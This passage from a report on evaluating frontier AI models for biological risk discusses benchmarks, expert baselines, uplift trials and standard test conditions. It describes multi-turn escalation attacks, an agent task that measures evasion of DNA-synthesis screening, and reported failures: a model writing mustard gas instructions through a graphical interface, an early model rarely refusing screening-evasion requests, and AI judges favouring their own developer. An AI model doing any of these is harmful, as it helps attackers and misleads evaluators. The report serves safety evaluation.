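| Queries | 7 experts and 8 non-experts | 2,991 | 1,361 (46%) |
| Prompts | Prompt writing, red teaming and existing benchmarks | More than 7,000 | 1,010 (about 14%) |

The experts looked for tasks specific to biological weapons that would probably remain necessary for at least five years. They marked each as essential or merely helpful and estimated how much a language model could assist with it.

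At least three people, including at least one expert, then wrote queries for each task. If the experts expected AI to help extensively with a task, five people wrote queries for it, including at least two experts. The non-experts were graduate students or people with similar backgrounds, and had little or no training in biology. Their role was to think of questions that an attacker without technical expertise might have. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody who develops such benchmarks has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so developers have to rely on past cases and deduction.

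The researchers cut the list of queries by more than half. They removed those that people could easily answer without AI and those that nobody could understand, and merged queries that meant the same thing. They also took out questions about terrorism in general, which they kept for possible use in other tests. Some queries were so specific that they were really prompts, and the researchers saved these for the next stage.

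*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes the creation of the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3). The team gathered more than 7,000 candidate prompts from a web-based writing exercise, red teaming and existing benchmarks. It then removed duplicates and assessed the prompts for general quality and what it calls uplift diagnosticity, which left 1,010.

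A prompt is diagnostic in this sense if people can't easily answer it with ordinary search tools. The information may not be on the web, the question may need further analysis, finding all the information may take hours, or an ordinary search may give a wrong answer. The soda bread item would fail this check, because a search for soda bread with a soapy taste would probably find the cause within minutes, but it still did well on the D measure. Diagnosticity compares a model with a search engine, while D compares models with each other, so a test meant to make both comparisons needs both checks.

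Diagnosticity can also change over time. If someone publishes a clear explanation, a question that took hours to research may then take minutes. A good answer to a diagnostic prompt shows only that the model could help, because the researchers did not test whether novices could use the answers.

#### The pilot

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tested one open model on B3. They do not name the model because it refused so few questions, about 8.1%, under conditions meant to keep refusals low. They combined two runs and removed duplicates, refusals and nonsensical answers, including a few in which the model mistook the name of a bacterium for Brussels sprouts. This left 942 answers to mark.

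Fifteen experts each rated about 200 to 400 answers, or roughly three to six ratings per answer. They scored accuracy, completeness and safety from 0 to 10, with a higher safety score meaning a *more* hazardous answer. They also rated how novel the answer was and how likely a user would be to accept it. Each scale had written descriptions. For example, an accuracy of 6 means mostly accurate with at least one significant error, and 8 means only minor errors.

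The researchers took the median rating for each answer and discarded any rating more than a quarter of the scale away from it. This changed the medians by less than 2%. The rule needs some care on a safety test, because a grader who disagrees may be the only one who noticed a dangerous detail.

The model averaged 7.32 for accuracy, 4.75 for completeness and 3.43 for hazard. Its answers were often right but seldom complete enough to act on. The researchers measured uplift by counting how many answers scored at least 6, for cautious users, or at least 8, for those willing to tolerate more risk.

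| Rule for counting an answer as a concern | Threshold of 6 | Threshold of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous, *or* both accurate and complete | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| Hazardous, accurate *and* complete | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The same answers score anywhere from 1% to nearly 48%, depending on the rule. Ackerman and colleagues treat the looser rule as an upper bound on the risk and the stricter one as a lower bound. They convert these percentages to letter grades, add a grade for a combined risk score, and average the three. The model gets B+ overall at the cautious threshold and A− at the tolerant one, although its accuracy alone gets an F at both. They conclude that the model's risk is relatively low.

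Anyone who reuses the method should check the arithmetic first. The published formula for the combined risk score is:

risk score = (1 − acceptance penalty) × (1 + novelty boost) × (5 × hazard) × (accuracy × completeness / 2)

The researchers then reduce the score according to how often the model refuses. The formula probably contains a misprint, with a multiplication sign where there should be a plus. With the average ratings, the last two terms are about 17.2 and 17.4. Multiplying them gives roughly 298, far above the reported average risk score of 32.8 and the thresholds of 55 and 70. Adding them gives 34.5, which is close to the reported average, and makes the maximum score 100.

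The breakdown by category has a similar problem. It puts between 76% and 94% of answers in each category above the cautious threshold on the looser rule. Only 42.3% of all answers were complete enough and 17.8% hazardous enough, so at most 60.1% could pass that rule. The overall figure of 47.6% is within that limit, but the category figures can't all be correct.

The pilot covered only one model, so it couldn't show whether B3 distinguishes between models from different developers. To make that comparison, evaluators would have to use identical wording for every model. B3 comes in versions with blanks for the bacterium and the place, so two teams that fill them in differently are giving their models different tests.

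### What the conversion loses

A red-teamer who gets a vague answer can press for details, but that follow-up is lost when the exercise becomes a fixed question that ends after one reply. Ryan reports that Anthropic warned in a November 2026 post that a model may handle an opening request properly and still give way a few messages later, because people push it a little further each time. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a partner. Each question may look harmless, and the purpose becomes clear only from the whole conversation.

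Whether a test uses single prompts or longer conversations can change how models compare, as well as their scores. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the two formats ranked the same 15 models differently on safety.

Anthropic also objected to using refusal rates alone. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on such a test but fail a person in crisis. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding operational details. *BioTIER* addresses part of this problem by including 144 prompts that a model should answer alongside 398 that it should refuse, so a model that refuses everything gets 144 wrong.

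Separate test questions also lose the expert's judgement of a whole plan. Suppose a plan has ten steps that must all work, and a model has a 90% chance of giving correct advice on each. It would average 90% on a test with one question per step, but if its errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole plan would be right only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). A skilled user might improve those odds by correcting mistakes. But even if each step is correct, the steps might not fit together. Ackerman and colleagues note that choices in one part of an attack affect what the attacker needs to do in another, and an expert reading the whole plan can take this into account.

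*ABC-Bench* recommends choosing tasks that correspond to the steps of a pathway to harm, so that evaluators can estimate a model's chance of completing the whole pathway. This recovers some of the lost information, but the estimate still depends on how errors combine and which ones the user can fix.

The ability to find unexpected failures is the hardest part of red-teaming to preserve in test questions, because a test writer can't write a question about a failure that nobody has seen. Red-teamers working on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being told to. No existing set of text questions would have revealed the problem, but once it was known, OpenAI could build an evaluation that detects departures from the approved voices.

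A new way of using a model can have the same effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reports on pilot tests in which Anthropic's model operated a graphical interface. Anthropic found types of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only use. The previous model, Opus 4.5, behaved similarly in the same environment. A developer that repeated only its old text tests could have missed the weakness in both models.

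### Remedies and their costs

Evaluators can restore follow-up questions by testing whole conversations. According to Kumari, Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model writes. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. Using an AI user is more realistic than following a fixed script, in which the next question may make no sense after the previous answer.

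But the conversations now differ from model to model, so the test is less uniform. The skill of the simulated user also affects the score. A comparison needs the same simulated user for every model, several conversations per scenario and a fixed maximum length. Length matters because, under Anthropic's rule, a model with a 3% chance of an inappropriate response at each turn, independent of the other turns, fails 26% of ten-turn conversations and 46% of twenty-turn ones.

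Evaluators can judge a whole answer or plan by asking open questions and having experts mark the answers against a rubric. Ackerman and colleagues say that this takes far fewer resources than red teaming, though it is slower than automatic marking. It can still take a lot of expert time when there are many models. If 15 experts each mark 300 answers at five minutes per answer, one model takes 375 hours. Thirteen models, the number in Reflection's comparison, would take 4,875 hours.

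An AI model can mark answers much more cheaply, but Anthropic warns that such judges may miss harmful information or give higher scores to longer answers or to models from their own developer. A judge may also rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even though dangerous information follows. Anthropic recommends validating AI judges against human experts, who can mark a sample instead of every answer.

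A rubric also can't make up for uneven questions. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) graded replies from AI systems on four levels, from a refusal up to reasoning that suggested a workable process. Its exploratory red-team prompts were not fully uniform. The researchers also withheld the exact wording for safety reasons, so other evaluators can use the scale but can't repeat the comparison.

Only new red teaming can find failures that nobody has thought to test. Developers need it most when a model gains a new ability or a new way for people to use it, such as speech or control of a computer. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming takes a lot of time and money, can distress participants and can create knowledge that would help an attacker. External experts may also gain an unfair advantage in research or business from early access to a model.

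Finding enough suitable experts may also become a problem. As models improve, people need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is, and more effort to get a harmful one. Automated red teaming can save some of that effort by covering routine cases, leaving experts free for questions that still need their judgement.

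## Choosing the human and model scores to compare against

Human baselines, uplift studies and reference models all depend on choices that evaluators rarely report beside the final score, such as whom they recruited and how much time they allowed.

### Recruiting and testing experts

SecureBio described these choices in some detail for *ABC-Bench*, its test for AI agents (models that can run software and other tools). The test has three tasks. In Fragment Design, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a supplier can make and a laboratory can join together. Screening Evasion measures whether the agent could get round the checks that suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. In Liquid Handling Robot, the agent writes code for a machine that carries out a routine laboratory procedure. A program marks the answers and gives partial credit.

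SecureBio defined an expert as someone with a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of practical molecular biology, and two years of Python programming, and it checked people's CVs. It acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition and that other groups would get different scores. An excellent biologist who had never programmed would probably have done badly on these tasks, mostly for lack of programming skill.

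Tools caused a related problem. SecureBio framed every task as a coding exercise, which suits an AI agent, but a working biologist would normally design DNA by hand or with dedicated software. Giving people the same tools as the models can therefore understate what the people can do. SecureBio now thinks participants should use their usual tools, even if the models have different ones. This makes sense when the question is whether a model can replace an expert whom an attacker would otherwise need, because that expert wouldn't be limited to Python.

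Participants had at most five hours per task and received $200 for each task they finished, which is $40 an hour if they used the full time. Payment required reasonable effort but did not depend on the score. Participants spent 175 hours in total. If that total includes two submissions that SecureBio excluded as incomplete, they averaged almost five hours per submission, so the time limit may have lowered some scores. SecureBio suspects that participants would have done better with feedback after their first task, because some might then have spent longer checking their work. A bonus for correct answers might have had a similar effect.

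Evaluators also have to stop participants from using AI. Suppose 12 experts would each score 0.2 unaided, but four of them secretly use a model that scores 0.9. The group's mean rises to (8 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.9) / 12 = 0.43. A new model that scores 0.4 then seems slightly worse than the experts, although it scored twice what they would have unaided. To check for AI use, SecureBio took screenshots through the freelance marketplace Upwork and compared submissions with answers written by AI models. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the researchers supplied the laptops and blocked known AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines, on both the devices and the network. A few people in the internet group still admitted to some AI use.

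### How much a dozen experts can show

Only 9 to 13 people completed each *ABC-Bench* task, so the average expert score is very uncertain. An approximate 95% interval for it is:

interval = mean ± t × s / √n

Here n is the number of people, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t is about 2.2 for a group of 12. SecureBio published the standard error, s / √n, for each task, which is enough to calculate the intervals below.

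| Task | Experts | Mean expert score | Approximate 95% interval | Range of model scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 12 | 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.59 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Screening Evasion | 13 | 0.22 | 0.07 to 0.37 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 9 | 0.20 | 0 to 0.41 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

Every model with a published score scored above the top of the experts' interval, so recruiting more people of the same kind probably wouldn't put the experts ahead. It is much less clear how far ahead the models are. On Fragment Design, a model that scores 0.75 could be nearly 11 times as good as the average expert or only about 27% better. SecureBio would need about 70 experts to narrow the experts' interval on this task to plus or minus 0.10. At five hours each, that would take 350 hours, twice as long as the whole baseline took.

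The mean also hides how unevenly the experts did. SecureBio gives each model a percentile, which shows how many experts it beat. On Fragment Design, a model that scored 0.75 beat seven of the 12 experts, while one that scored 0.76 beat 11, so four experts must have scored about 0.75. A model with a perfect score also beat only 11, so the remaining expert must have had a perfect score too. Those five scores add up to about 4, which is practically all the points in the group (12 experts × the mean of 0.33), so the other seven experts must have scored zero or very close to it.

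No expert who took the test therefore scored near the mean of 0.33. SecureBio is correct that every model outperformed the median expert, but that expert scored about zero on this task, so a model could do this by earning almost any partial credit. The same calculation for Screening Evasion puts seven of the 13 experts near zero.

The zeros are hard to interpret. SecureBio corrected simple typos in the code before marking it, but still found mistakes in both the programming logic and the biology. Some participants may have understood the biology but failed to turn it into a working program. Evaluators could make this much easier to judge by publishing every participant's score without names.

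### How virologists took the Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has a different kind of expert baseline. Many of its questions include a laboratory image. Reflection reports that virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. It therefore measures skills useful for both legitimate and harmful work.

Virologists answering questions within their own specialities scored 22% on average, according to Wallace and colleagues. This is close to the 21.1% that Reflection used for the text questions.

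Testing people in their own field makes the comparison harder for the model, which has to answer questions from every speciality. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) uses this kind of comparison to argue that models sometimes outperform specialists in their own subject. Claude's score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) rose from below the expert score to well above it within a year.

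But when each expert answers different questions, their average score can mix results from easy and hard sets. Suppose one virologist gets 5 of 10 questions right in an easy speciality and another gets 1 of 10 in a hard one, for an average of 30%. A model that gets 7 of the easy questions and none of the hard ones scores 35%, so it beats the average but does worse than the second virologist. Comparing the model with each expert on that expert's own questions avoids this problem. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites such a comparison, in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

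For OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, biologists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that could not be found online, then added questions about what might have gone wrong. Twelve other biologists and the models answered the same 52 questions, each about a different procedure. This design is simpler to interpret than one with separate question sets, but it suits a test whose questions are general enough for one group to attempt them all.

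### What "the expert score" can mean

The biology tests that Wallace and colleagues used to assess gpt-oss came with several kinds of expert reference score. For finding errors in laboratory protocols, OpenAI used the 80th percentile, a score of 54% that about four-fifths of the experts didn't exceed. For a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge, it took the experts' most common (modal) answer to each question and marked those answers as if one person had given them all, which produced a score of 80%. For long written answers, it used an approximate expert score of 20%, and for VCT it used the expert average of 22%.

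The modal answer is in effect the vote of a panel of experts, and it can score much higher than the typical expert because individual mistakes cancel out. Suppose five experts each get three of five questions right (60%). On each of the first three questions, four experts are right. On the fourth, two are right and the other three all choose different wrong answers, so the correct answer is still the most common one. On the fifth, one is right and the other four choose the same wrong answer. The modal answer is right on four of the five questions and scores 80%.

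SecureBio reports that the HPCT reference of 31%, which appears beside Beam's scores, is higher than the median score of expert biologists on questions chosen for their fields.

The choice of scores can change whether a model appears to outperform experts. In an invented example, ten experts score 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 30, 40, 50, 50 and 80%, the experts' most common answer to each question gives a combined score of 65%, and the model scores 45%.

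| Expert reference | Score | Where the model stands |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 30% | Above |
| Mean of the experts | 35% | Above |
| 80th percentile | 50% | Below |
| Modal answer | 65% | Below |
| Best expert | 80% | Below |

A developer could truthfully say that the fine-tuned gpt-oss "exceeds expert performance" or that it "falls short of experts". Wallace and colleagues reported that it passed the expert reference on long written answers, but that models fell far short of experts at finding errors in protocols. Some of that contrast may come from comparing the model with a strong expert on one test and an approximate expert score on the other. Readers can't tell how much unless OpenAI publishes the median expert score for both tests.

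For safety decisions, the median expert score is usually the better trigger because a model reaches it sooner. If a company waits to add safeguards until its model beats the best experts, the model may already be as useful as most of the specialists an attacker could recruit. A higher score is a better reference for claims that a model can replace experts in legitimate work, where overstating its ability could cause serious mistakes.

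### Uplift and its control group

None of these references shows what a person could do with the model. For that, evaluators need to measure uplift, which they can express as a difference:

uplift = (score of people with the model) − (score of people without it)

Reporting both this and the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues use is safer, because the ratio can be large even when the success rate is low.

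The result depends heavily on the control group. Vaccaro and colleagues want its members to have web search and their other usual resources, so that the study doesn't understate what people can do without AI. In Anthropic's written trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. The control group used the internet, and the other participants also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts marked the plans.

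Repeating such a trial can change the ratio a lot. In a table of published studies, Vaccaro and colleagues list a ratio of 2.1 from Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A later trial of the same kind of task gave that model a ratio of 1.5, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The newer Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 in the later trial but 1.82 when the task was to reconstruct a virus. Anthropic didn't publish the number of participants for any of these trials, so readers can't tell how much of the variation was chance.

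The task also has to be hard enough that some people fail and easy enough that some succeed. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and basic procedures. It found no sign of uplift, but the participants without Claude did surprisingly well, which left little room for the model to help. In the larger trial that followed, the task was too hard.

### The randomised laboratory trial

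The non-profit Active Site ran that trial in the summer of 2025 with the 153 novices mentioned earlier. They spent up to eight weeks in a laboratory, working alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They knew what they had to achieve but received no instructions on how to do it. The group with AI could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before the researchers assigned the groups, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

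Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes completing all the core tasks as the most demanding measure. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them all (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

The researchers planned the trial expecting 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, many more than actually did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. The forecasters predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it, which was also far too high. Because so few people succeeded in either group,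 the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Results on the individual tasks were more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a ratio of 1.25. That difference was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also finished the cell task about six days sooner.

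After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate uses more of the data than the count of people who completed everything. But because the researchers chose this analysis after learning so little from the planned one, its result deserves less weight than one from an analysis fixed in advance.

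The trial's results are hard to reconcile with the fivefold increase in the number of capable novices that Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example, but they don't rule out a doubling. If a doubling would be dangerous, the trial was too small to be reassuring.

Participants in the trial began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and received GPT-5 only for the last weeks. They didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through to the end. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include developers of the tested models, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

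### From test scores to laboratory work

OpenAI's o3 had beaten most virologists on written questions a few months before the trial, yet novices who could use o3 and several similar models showed little clear improvement in laboratory work. On written tasks, however, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts.

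Part of the explanation may be that laboratory work requires skills people can't learn from text. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. But this can't be the whole explanation, because more than half the group without AI learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult because it requires hands-on skill.

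Novices may also get less out of a model than the experts who write the questions for tests such as VCT. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a second ratio that would show this:

S = (score of people with the model) / (the higher of the people's score alone and the model's score alone)

Suppose novices score 10% alone, the model scores 60% alone, and novices with the model score 40%. Their uplift ratio is 4, which is large, but S is only 0.67 because they score a third lower than the model does alone. In the trial, people who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

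Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models' mistakes were also to blame. They re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks from the molecular cloning task, in which people had to choose pieces of DNA and then assemble them. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to produce the correct DNA, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle.

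But many of the 56 had requested other pieces along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41%, compared with 20% for all 60. The rate might be lower for the other 31, even with the right pieces and method, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions.

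In SecureBio's own laboratory check for *ABC-Bench*, where these obstacles were smaller, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote code for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. A human assistant gave the model the instructions from a commercial kit, photographs of the robot and the positions of the materials, and returned any error messages until the code ran. All three runs produced the correct DNA. The model did better than in the simulated version of the task, probably because the assistant reported errors to it, whereas in the simulation it didn't always check its own work.

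Three successes are too few to establish that the method is reliable, because a method that works only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three attempts about 5% of the time. SecureBio also used a standard procedure and had no comparison group, so the check can't show how much the model added. It does show that a good score on the robot task can carry over to a real machine when the person helping knows how to operate it.

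The two results are compatible. In SecureBio's check, a robot handled the liquids, and the model received error messages it could use to identify its mistakes. Active Site's novices had to do the work by hand and often couldn't tell which step had gone wrong. Expert-level test scores are therefore good evidence of a model's knowledge, but not of how many novices would succeed with its help. Cheaper laboratory automation could help more novices succeed even if the models don't improve.

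OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI was concerned that tests built from the charts and images in scientific papers miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. The new tasks should show whether a model can interpret a messy experiment, but they still don't test how a novice performs in the laboratory.

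A trial with current models would be more informative, but as Steph Guerra of the research organisation RAND points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), nobody can run a study in which participants build an actual biological weapon. Even the safe substitutes are slow and expensive. In their November 2026 analysis, Rodriguez and colleagues still discussed laboratory trials with more advanced models as something for the future.

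### When earlier models are the better reference

A developer often has only days to find out whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one. For example, SecureBio received access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). It found mixed changes in biology from earlier models, but no distinct jump. Four days would not have been enough to recruit a new group of experts, let alone run an eight-week trial.

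Comparing a model with earlier ones can also reveal weakened safeguards. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its external filters switched off and found that it rarely refused requests on the screening-evasion test, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused under the same condition. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on that task. Expert scores can show how difficult a task is, but they could not have revealed this fault.

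Reference models are also useful when evaluators revise a test. Evaluators can run the old models on the new questions in a day or two, but for a new human baseline they have to recruit new participants or bring back the old ones. On tests where every new model already outscores the experts, evaluators can tell which model is ahead only by comparing it with other models.

A good set of reference models should include models of different strength, in fixed versions and with their safeguards in the same state. The danger of at least one should have been judged by other means. Suppose three reference models score 20, 35 and 50, and their developers have judged the 35-point model safe to release and the 50-point model to need strong safeguards. A new model that scores 42 falls between those two and needs a closer look. Without the judgements, evaluators would know only that it scored higher than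 two models and lower than one. Open-weight models are convenient as references because evaluators can keep an exact copy, whereas a company may change or withdraw a closed model.

People are still needed to make the judgements, and for any new threat for which nobody has assessed the older models. A study can also combine the two kinds of reference by giving the control group an older model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to make an AI training program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

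This measures what the new model adds for people who already have AI, which is increasingly the realistic comparison. Like Reflection's trial of Beam and Kimi K3, the pilot had no group without AI. If an earlier study had found that people did the same work 1.5 times as fast with Opus 4.6 as without AI, multiplying the two figures would suggest a total speed-up of 2.7 times, but this is reasonable only if the task and the kind of participants were the same in both studies.

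Vaccaro and colleagues would like to use existing trials to predict the results of new ones. Their proposed model estimates uplift from a weighted sum of a model's test scores:

U ≈ β₁ × (score on test 1) + β₂ × (score on test 2) + …

Researchers would fit the weights, β₁, β₂ and so on, to trials they have already run. Developers could then calculate an estimate for each new model and save human trials for spot checks or for models whose estimated uplift exceeds a set limit. So far there is little data to fit the weights to. Of the nine experiments in the table by Vaccaro and colleagues, four give no ratio, and the other five cover four different tasks.

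## Testing different developers' models under the same conditions

Comparing models from different developers only works if evaluators run them all in the same way. Even one agency can publish different scores for the same model on the same test. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave the Chinese open-weight model a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench. A joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, first published about two weeks later, gave it 24%, and neither document explains the change. Kimi K3 scored 32% in the joint assessment, 8 points more than GLM-5.2. Comparing Kimi K3's score with the earlier figure for GLM-5.2 would overstate the gap by about a third.

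### What to fix before testing

Evaluators can prevent many such discrepancies by settling eight conditions before the first run and publishing them with the scores.

| Condition | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact name, the date of the test and, for an open-weight model, which copy |
| Safeguards | Which filters, monitors and trained refusals were active |
| Question set | The version of the test, and which questions if only some |
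| Answer format | One choice, several choices or free text |
| Tools and agent software | Web search, documents, code, and the program that runs the model |
| Reasoning budget | The effort setting, and any limit on text, time or money |
| Attempts | The number per question, and whether the score is the average or the best |
| Grader | A program, an AI judge or people, with the marking rule |

A product name doesn't identify a *model version* precisely enough, because developers keep adjusting the system around the model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless or borderline biology questions on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% a week later. Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of hazardous requests at first and about 80% roughly a month later. SecureBio traced both changes to blocks in the companies' interfaces, outside the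 models. An evaluator who tested one company's model in October and another's in November could mistake a new filter setting for a difference in ability.

Safeguards can reduce a model's score to zero. Wallace and colleagues report that the released version of gpt-oss scored 0.0 on OpenAI's test of long written biology answers because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to comply, it scored higher than the expert reference.

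The choice of test questions can reverse a ranking. In CAISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview outscored GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench (57.2% to 40.7%) but scored lower on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges (65.6% to 70.5%). The result can also depend on who picks the tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models released about two months before it. In the results from CAISI, which had committed to its tests in advance and included some that were not public, V4 Pro matched a model released about eight months before it.

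Tool failures can look like a lack of knowledge. In the robot task of *ABC-Bench*, AI agents regularly looked for a laboratory kit's manual, but their web tool couldn't fetch it. The human participants could read it online, so SecureBio put a copy where the agents could open it. Scores can also be affected by the agent software, or scaffold, which carries out the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, tend to be lower than other evaluators', and CAISI thinks the likely reasons are its instructions, agent software and token budget.

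Evaluators often limit a model's *budget* in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, but they can also limit its time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network, Zero Energy, that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into on every completed run. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. With a 24-hour limit, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have succeeded, but no more than half of GPT-6 Astra's.

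Two models given the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts to run. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Claude run. Evaluators therefore have to decide whether to hold tokens, time or money equal, and the threat model should guide that choice. They can also check whether the limit affects the result. When AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and used a larger set of tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

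How attempts are counted can determine whether a comparison shows a difference between models. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, and it completed the attack once. The most capable closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. All three models pass if one success is enough, but their average success rates are 10%, 60% and 70%.

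A *grader* can reject correct work. The *ABC-Bench* grader is a program that reads an answer only if the model submits it in an exact layout. If a model solves 80 of 100 tasks but gets the layout wrong on 15 of those 80, such a program gives it a score of 65. Evaluators should read a sample of the failed answers to find these errors. If they then change the grader, they need to mark every model's answers again.

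### How an answer format hid an improvement

One example comes from VCT, a test of practical problem-solving in virology. OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3 gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at solving such problems. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which the model must mark every correct answer and no wrong ones, and retested both models.

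| Format | o1 | o3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% | 0 points |
| Mark all the correct answers | 35% | 44% | 9 points |

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compare the two results in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which checks companies' reports against STREAM, a reporting standard. They suggest that the easier format may have been saturated, meaning that scores had reached a ceiling where the test no longer separated the models. This can happen well below 100%, for instance if the remaining questions are ambiguous or need a skill that both models lack.

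The easier format also gives full marks for partial knowledge. Suppose that a question has five statements. To pick one correct answer, a model only has to recognise that statement or rule out the other four. To mark all the correct answers, it has to judge all five. If it judges each statement correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting the question right is:

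P = p^5

With p = 0.81 the chance is 35%, and with p = 0.85 it is 44%. A 4-point difference in judging single statements is therefore enough to produce the 9-point difference between o1 and o3. Real questions vary in length and errors are rarely independent, so this is an illustration, not an estimate of what the two models know.

Guessing has a smaller effect. A random guess among five options is right 20% of the time, while marking five statements at random is fully correct only about 3% of the time (1/32). If one model knows the answers to 9% more of the questions than another, and both guess the rest from five options, the gap in their scores shrinks to 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 points. Guessing alone would therefore not have hidden the whole difference between o1 and o3.

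The harder format barely separates some pairs of weak models. If two models judge single statements correctly 30% and 40% of the time, they get only 0.2% and 1% of the questions right. The easier format might suit them better, so evaluators who expect to compare weak and strong models could run both.

Format may not explain the whole change in the VCT scores, because OpenAI had used an early version of the test with a slightly different set of questions. Google DeepMind also used the early version, with the one-answer format, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic used the all-answers format for Claude Opus 4. Readers therefore could not directly compare the results the three companies published in the spring of 2025, even though all three appeared to have used the same virology test.

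The choice of format also affects the comparison with people. The virologists averaged 22% on the harder format, and o3 scored 44% on it, twice as high. Comparing the virologists' average with o3's 59% on the easier format would put the model's score at 2.7 times theirs. Reed and colleagues point out the same mismatch for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Counting refusals

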